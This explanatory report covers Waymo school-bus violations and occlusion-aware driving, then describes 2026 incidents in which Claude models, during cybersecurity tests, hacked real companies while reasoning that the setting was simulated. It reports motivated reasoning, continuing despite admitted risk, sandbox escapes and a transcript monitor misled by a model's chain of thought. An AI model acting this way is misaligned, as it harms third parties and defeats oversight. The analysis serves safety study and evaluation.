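In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while children were getting on or off. The Baidu cars in Wuhan made the opposite mistake by standing still when they should have moved. In Tempe and San Francisco, the sensors had detected the victim several seconds before the crash, but a child near a bus may never have been in view, so the car has to decide how to treat a place it can't see.

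American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. Other drivers generally must stop and wait while these signals are on. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to make children walk far enough ahead of the bus for its driver to see them.

### What the cars did

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives this account. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

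Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, by NHTSA official Topka (2025), cites 19 cases there by 24 November. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. These counts are minimums, because a district without cameras would miss most such events.

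In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was still crossing. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* cites a local station's review of 22 recordings, seven of which showed children.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the buses and were stopping or had stopped for them. But Waymo had also designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

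The car therefore had a false belief about whether it was blocking another vehicle, and a rule that let this belief outweigh the stop signals. Waymo changed the rule so that the car no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying put for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall report also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses, but not whether Waymo corrected the prediction. With the new rule, the car should stay put even if it still wrongly believes it is in the way, but it must recognise the bus's signals. According to The Autopian, Waymo told Reuters that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible.

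The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. The school districts' counts are higher and start earlier. If any of Atlanta's nine cases happened before the August release, they must have had another cause.

### A wrong answer from a remote helper

A case on 12 January 2026 had another cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Three other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passed before an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by the vehicle behind it. These are preliminary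 findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The car was right to stop and ask about the bus, but the employee's wrong answer gave it a false belief. The investigators have not yet explained why the employee answered wrongly. The employee may have had a poor view of the bus or taken the passing traffic as a sign that it was inactive, but both explanations are guesses.

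A remote answer is evidence, and like a sensor reading it can be wrong. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and that remote staff get such questions wrong one time in 50. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is about one chance in six, a large risk to take to avoid a short wait. The NTSB doesn't describe how Waymo's software weighs a reply, but if the software simply replaces its own belief with the answer, it acts as though that chance were zero. It would make sense to treat the two answers differently, since a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait a little longer. The software could accept a "yes" at once but check a "no" with a second person or its own clear view of the folded arm.

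Before this incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how the software or a remote employee decides whether a car may pass a stopped bus. It is unclear how many of the other cases involved a wrong remote answer. In the Cruise crash, remote staff might have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. In Austin, the car did wait, and the remote employee's mistake caused the violation.

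### Whether the fix worked

Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that the update was in place, but it did not finish installing it until 17 November. The district complained of five violations after that statement, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB has since added one from 25 March to its investigation.

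In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is confidential and was left out of the public filing.

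The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. Austin's count fell from 19 cases in roughly the first three months of the school year to five in the next two, which suggests some improvement, though those two months included the winter holidays. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

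The district asked Waymo to suspend service while its buses were running, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and did better around them than human drivers. In a statement quoted by Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

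Human drivers pass stopped buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds when Waymo's total was 24. But comparing rates also requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA has asked the company to provide. An Austin police official made a different comparison, saying that about 98% of people who received one violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Because Waymo's cars all run the same software, one could say that a single driver committed all 24 violations, though that driver was operating many cars at once.

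Twenty-four passes without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if a car had a 10% chance of hitting a child each time it passed a bus, there would be about an 8% chance of no collisions in 24 passes. The pedestrian-injury figure is based on far more driving, but very little of that driving involves children crossing in front of a bus.

### Why an empty view is weak evidence near a bus

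In the recall report, Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians remained "fully functional" while its cars drove past stopped buses. But sensors can't detect a child behind the bus. A car passing the bus may not detect a child walking around the front until the child steps into its lane.

The bus itself is evidence that such a child may be there. Suppose the chance that a child is about to cross is one in 10,000 at an ordinary spot on the road, and one in ten at a bus with its lights flashing. In both places something hides half the positions where the child could be. The car scans the visible half perfectly and finds nobody. By the formula from the Cruise case, the chance that a child is about to cross from in front of the bus is still

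(0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3%

At the ordinary spot, it is about one in 20,000. The sensor reading is the same in both places, but the prior is very different.

The law on school buses requires drivers to wait even if they believe that no child is there, so they don't have to make this estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the bus's signals. If the Atlanta car couldn't have seen the stop sign from its position, then not seeing it was no evidence that the driver had folded it away. A stopped school bus with children getting off was good evidence that the sign was out.

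### The child who ran out in Santa Monica

Unlike stopped school buses, most things that hide a person don't have flashing lights. On 23 January 2026, cars were queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction braked but hit her. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she reported minor injuries.

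In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is right, the car's detection and braking worked well. But in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison seems to start both drivers at the same speed, so it doesn't show whether the car should already have been going slower.

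The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching the child, assuming that Waymo's estimate of the impact speed is right, that reaction time and braking force were the same, and that she appeared at the same distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. The car would also have travelled less far before the brakes took effect.

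### How to plan for someone who may be there

Engineers can make a car slow down before anyone appears. At each moment, the software

1. marks every area that its sensors can't see and that could hold a person;
2. works out how far a person could get from there in each fraction of a second to come;
3. moves only if it would still have a way to stop before entering any place that such a person could reach.

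The software repeats the calculation as the car moves and its sensors detect more. It can also store which areas the sensors recently showed to be empty, since nobody can be there now unless they have had time to walk in.

Koschi and Althoff (2021), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, calculate the set of all positions that a visible or hidden road user could reach under stated limits on movement and behaviour, instead of predicting one likely path. If the car avoids the whole set, it is guaranteed to avoid the road user whichever path they take. The guarantee fails if the road user moves in a way that the limits exclude.

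Take a car approaching a parked van that blocks the view up to a point 10 metres ahead. Someone could step out at that point, directly into the car's path. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its highest safe speed v is the one at which reacting and braking together take exactly 10 metres:

0.5v + v²/12 = 10

If the view is blocked up to a point 10 metres ahead, the car's maximum safe speed is about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. At 20 metres, it is 46 km/h. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the maximum at 10 metres falls to 23 km/h.

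Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed similar calculations as a legal and engineering standard in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines safe distances and how a car should respond when it gets closer than that. One of its rules is to be careful where visibility is limited. The car has to allow for hidden road users moving at any reasonable speed, but it isn't to blame if it can't avoid one moving unreasonably fast.

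The model's distance formula also accounts for the car speeding up during its reaction time. If the car in the example could be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the person appears, its highest safe speed is 27 km/h instead of 30.

### The objection that traffic would stop

A car that assumes there is someone behind every obstacle will never get anywhere. In the example, this assumption limits the car to 19 km/h when it is 5 metres from the van's corner and to zero at the corner, so it could never pass the van.

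One reply is that people can move only so fast. A person behind the van isn't in the car's path yet, and has to cross the gap between the van and the car first. If that takes T seconds, the car is safe when it can either stop short of the person's path or get its front past before they arrive. One of these is always possible if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car would cover in T seconds:

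0.5v + v²/12 ≤ Tv, so v ≤ 12(T − 0.5)

The table gives the highest safe speed for a car passing a row of parked vehicles.

| Gap beside the car | Someone walks out at 1.5 m/s | A child runs out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 13 km/h | None |
| 2 m | 36 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 65 km/h | 22 km/h |

The calculation leaves out people who run into the side of the car, and it assumes that the car detects a person as soon as they step clear of the parked vehicles. Even so, it lets traffic move when pedestrians walk and there is room to leave a wide gap. But the result depends heavily on the person's assumed speed, and a nine-year-old can run faster than 3 m/s.

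Local traffic rules can also narrow down what hidden road users might do. A car can normally assume that nobody will walk out from behind a lorry on a motorway, and that hidden traffic won't come the wrong way down a one-way street. Koschi and Althoff use traffic rules like this, but stop applying a rule to a particular road user who has broken it. This exception helps only once the road user is visible. The software in Tempe shows the danger of relying on such rules for pedestrians, because it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

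Using probabilities is more flexible. With the harms weighted as in the Tempe example, the car should slow down if the chance of a child running out is above one in 1,000. That chance might be one in 500 beside a school at drop-off time and one in a million on the same street at 3 a.m., so the car should slow down near the same parked cars at drop-off time but not at 3 a.m.

Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, estimate the risk from hidden road users by adding imaginary ones to the hidden areas. These "phantom agents" represent different kinds of road user that behave differently, and the software tracks how the hidden areas change as the car moves. In simulations, the method balanced caution against keeping traffic moving, but the researchers say it still needs testing on real roads.

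This approach gives up the guarantee. It also requires good estimates of rare events, and the average risk over a whole day would be far too low outside a school at half past eight. An estimate based on collisions would miss most of the children who ran out, because drivers usually stop in time. A cautious designer could use probabilities to choose the normal speed and still require that any remaining collision be slow enough to survive. A later section discusses worst-case rules in general.

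None of these replies makes it safe to pass a stopped school bus in the next lane. The gap between the car and the bus is often little more than a metre, and a child running at 3 m/s crosses 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, before the car in the example has begun to brake. A hidden child is also likely, because the bus has stopped to let children on or off.

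## Claude models that took real companies for a simulation, 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, treating those systems as part of the exercise. Unlike the cars in the previous sections, which were wrong about a person or a bus, these models were wrong about the setting itself. Nobody was physically hurt, but the attacks exposed or put at risk the data of people who depended on the systems.

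Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, commissioned the tests and designed the experiments on what went wrong. It published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which followed in September, is much longer and more critical.

### How the tests reached the internet

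Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to it. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

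Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A search of 141,006 runs found three incidents. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August it found runs the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

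### What each model believed

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the intended target, searched more widely, and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, described the website and its users as real. The model still assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when it lost access.

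Claude Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that it was not in a simulation. It reached the internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions and soon decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account. Fifteen outside systems, all probably run by security companies that scan new software, installed the package. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

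Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it relied on the date, 2026, which it took as proof of staging, and on its failure to recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. A model's training data stops at some date, so a later date can look wrong to it even when it is correct. When the security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

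The third model was an internal one that Anthropic had built for research. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model came across the internet. It tested whether this internet was real, reasoned at length about the results, and decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one organisation's systems. It ended the attack only after more than 450 further actions, when it recognised a real company's name and declared the company out of scope.

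In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. It never called its surroundings a simulation, but it described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others.

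### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It wrote that the models had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. That view is defensible, because the people running the test had told the models that there was no internet, and designers of such exercises routinely add realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence of a real one. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, and thought that a human participant would probably have realised that the package was going to the real PyPI. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

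By the end of August, Anthropic's view had shifted. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports an interim analysis in which the company named "motivated reasoning" and recklessness as possible faults in the models but still blamed the design of the tests. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they read evidence selectively to favour a conclusion that let them continue the task. It also found that they were reckless, meaning they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* fairly describes the September document as contradicting the July explanation.

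The two explanations call for different fixes. If the models' belief was reasonable, disconnecting the test machines and writing accurate instructions would be enough. If the models misread good evidence, they could make the same mistake in a correctly configured environment.

### Whether the evidence supported the belief

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

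The gap overstates the bias, partly because the researchers asked the copies whether each output was real or simulated, while nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet. A model with good reason to think it is in a simulation may sensibly assume that a realistic web page is simulated too.

The same comparison for the internal model is fairer, because it covers only the period when the model was trying to decide whether the internet was real. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model took 31% as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Some of the evidence was mixed. The certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies were implausibly fast.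 In 75% of the researchers' replays of this period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke.

Enough weak evidence should have outweighed even a strong trust in the instructions. Suppose the statement about the internet made a model 99.9% sure that it was in a simulation, so that the odds of reality were 1 to 999. Suppose also that each sign of reality was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs, far fewer than Mythos 5 received, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability of reality to about 51%.

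The signs were not independent, however, since a designer who builds one realistic service will probably build others. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same signs as the real one, so no number of signs could correct a model's belief that it is in such a replica (a later section covers beliefs that evidence cannot correct). But a perfect replica would be extremely expensive to build for one exercise, so the model should have given it a very low prior probability. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation, although its plan had led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of such an exercise.

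Training may explain why the prior was too high. Claude models learn in many simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that they may therefore lean towards believing they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the setting was simulated. In one case it used a colleague's credit card. The model was right that the setting was simulated, but a prior that suits training can be badly wrong elsewhere, like the 1% occupancy rate in the first section.

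The better evidence of bias comes from a test in which researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, although most of what it had seen in between looked real. Late in the run, the figure rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript to save space. An earlier condensation had coincided with a fall, so the effect of condensing is unclear.

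Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the researchers promised that the answer would be a private note. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time.

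Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with a tool that turns it into short descriptions in English. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that it was real. This may mean the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

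### Doubt that did not stop the attack

The researchers tested whether true beliefs would have prevented the attacks by restarting each model from a point in its transcript, changing what it had just read, and recording what it did next. The table shows the share of these replays in which the model continued the attack.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
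| | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
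| Internal model | None | 94.5% |
| | Details changed so that the company looked fictional | 100% |
| | A neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning | 86% |
| | A sentence in its reasoning stating that the setting was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so proof of this made almost no difference to its behaviour. It was wrong about whether it had permission, and evidence about permission did change its behaviour. It questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

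The added signs of reality raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model took the harmful step about as often as before. The outright statement ended the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

All three models appear to have acted on false beliefs, since each dropped its original plan when told plainly that the target was real or off limits. But none reliably stopped when it only had reason for doubt, which is all a model would have in most real mistakes. With the first section's weights, a model should hold back if the chance that the target is real and outside the exercise exceeds about 0.1%. Mythos 5's estimates, 5% and then 1 or 2%, were well above that. When asked what the company was, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was a real business unrelated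 to the exercise at 25% on average.

By their own estimates, both models should have stopped. They gave those estimates when researchers asked, and may never have used them to choose an action. Still, the estimates show that better calibration would not have been enough, because even a model that is correctly 95% sure it is in a simulation would be reckless to attack a company.

The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looked in July. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But it might never stop if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

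These replays start partway through a run, so the model may be continuing a pattern from earlier in that run. In the longer replays, another Claude model invents the computers' responses. Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the percentages.

### Stating the limits and letting the model stop

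The easiest remedy is to tell the model what it may attack. The researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's transcript, near points where it took harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came last in the transcript, the model stopped at once 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely.

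Rules given at the start of a long run may still help. Mythos 5 was already committed to its plan when it read these reminders, and a rule in its original instructions might have kept it from adopting the plan. A later Anthropic test called Siren provides some evidence for this. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes how researchers gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks in sandboxes, closed working areas with a deliberate gap. Adding six rules and a description of the sandbox to the instructions made the models leave it between 68% and 96% less often. Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of cases, and the newest models in about 2% or fewer.

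According to @IT, Anthropic now requires outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the instructions, and to check the sandbox before a test begins. The sandbox check matters more if the model ignores its instructions, since a closed network works whatever the model believes. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, so a rule that named the fictional company without listing the exact machines might not have stopped it.

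A model also needs a way to give up. The researchers changed the internal model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if it believed the environment had failed and gave a valid reason. When they restarted it from the moment it discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When they restarted it while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Without this permission, it responded to clear proof that its surroundings were real by searching for another target that might be simulated. The early Opus 4.6 would presumably have done no harm if its quit command had worked.

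These models had no acceptable way to fail their task, and holding back meant failing it. The Siren researchers tried a related remedy, giving models a tool to report a gap in the sandbox to the people in charge. This reduced by 7 to 33 percentage points the share of scenarios in which models left the sandbox.

Giving a model permission to stop has a drawback, because the model can also use biased reasoning to get out of work. Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, and about 19% of the episodes it flagged in Mythos 5's training were invented excuses to give up. This may be why the experiment required a valid reason for stopping.

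Anthropic has training exercises that teach a model to accept failure. The task is impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these exercises and one without, and chose the one without because employees found it more usable. The company had worried that the exercises made the model lazy, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake. The chosen version was also penalized in training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Asking somebody would have been the easiest way to find out whether the internet was real, if anyone had been there to answer, but Anthropic does not report testing the effect of the penalty separately.

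In a later experiment, the researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it further on a wider set of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, it averaged 2.8, compared with 5.2 before the extra training and 4.1 for the released model. That is a clear improvement, but the scores come from a language model grading simulated scenarios, and they rate the reasoning rather than the harm done.

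### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and reckless actions, would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's chain of thought described everything as simulated and the monitor therefore treated the actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

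Reading a model's reasoning is often useful because it can reveal a plan before the model acts, but in this case the monitor picked up the model's false belief from it. A Patriot operator who sees only the computer's label for an aircraft has the same problem. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would lose evidence in other cases. The same monitor would have flagged the internal model's attack mainly because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused. It may be better to have one monitor read the reasoning and another judge only the actions.

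Other monitors gave mixed results:

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the transcript afterwards | flags about 50% of actions during the attack | flags about 1% | catches it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Automatic check before each action in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | blocks 55% | blocks 66% | blocks 7% |
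| Filters against cyberattacks in released models | end the session | end the session | end the session |

The filters look best, but they would also have ended the sessions if the network had been closed. They are triggered by the exercise itself, which is an instruction to attack something, so testers cannot leave them on. The check before each action probably did badly on the internal model because the check was instructed not to block legitimate capture-the-flag work, which the attack resembled. Anthropic has built monitors that block an action when a model tries to leave its sandbox, and says they catch these incidents reliably. Because it built them after the incidents, their performance on the next unfamiliar case is harder to predict.

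### Whether newer models would do it again

The researchers built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. They counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

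The newer models are much better than Mythos 5 but not obviously better than their other predecessors. The released version of Opus 4.6 scored 21% on the test and Opus 4.7 scored 22%. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models closely, and the results support its view that Mythos 5 was an outlier more than they support a steady improvement. When the researchers replayed the original transcripts with Opus 5, it never took Mythos 5's next step but almost always took the internal model's.

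A simulated replication is weak evidence about this error, because a model inside a simulation cannot mistake the real world for one. In every run with severe harm, the model had concluded, correctly, that the systems or the people in it were fake. The researchers had left clues by accident, since a language model wrote the messages that supposedly came from people. The test cannot distinguish between a model that reasons well from such clues and one that assumes a simulation whenever that suits the task. The software running the test is also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

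The test does show what a model is willing to do once it believes nothing is real. That matters because a model may not be able to tell reliably whether its setting is real. A model that behaved the same way in either case would be safe even when it was wrong.

Siren's results are more encouraging. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused material from outside its sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. These rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. Clubic adds that the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, more often than the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether the newer models are more careful because of their training or because they suspect a test. If it is the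 suspicion, they may be less careful when they believe the work is real. In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, models were less careful when they believed they were in an exercise, because harmful actions then seemed harmless.

### Evidence and criticism from outside Anthropic

A separate incident suggests that accidental internet access in the misconfigured tests was not the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI told The Record that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but that it had not anticipated how far the model would go and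 that some of the behaviour was potentially deceptive.

METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its findings on the incidents do not yet appear to be public. Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assess part of a company report from August, using that report alone. METR's November report on how quickly Anthropic is developing its models is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How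 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Outsiders can check little until the findings of an investigation are published. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but said in July that it could not release others because it needed to protect the victims. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic did not say when the Mythos 5 attack took place.

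In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, said that prosecutors would have to open an investigation if a victim filed a criminal complaint. He added that AI companies that use such incidents for marketing and fundraising are "playing with fire".

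## Detecting objects that fit no known class

The Claude models explained away evidence about their setting, whereas a driverless car that comes across a mattress or a tiger has no class that fits the object. Engineers want the software to output "unknown" instead of the least bad label, so that the planner can choose a cautious action. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an American estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

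### How the tests are built

Three public tests measure how well software detects unexpected objects in street scenes. The software gives every pixel of a photograph a score, which should be high if the pixel belongs to an unexpected object. Most of the networks tested were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from European cities, so "unexpected" usually means that an object fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.

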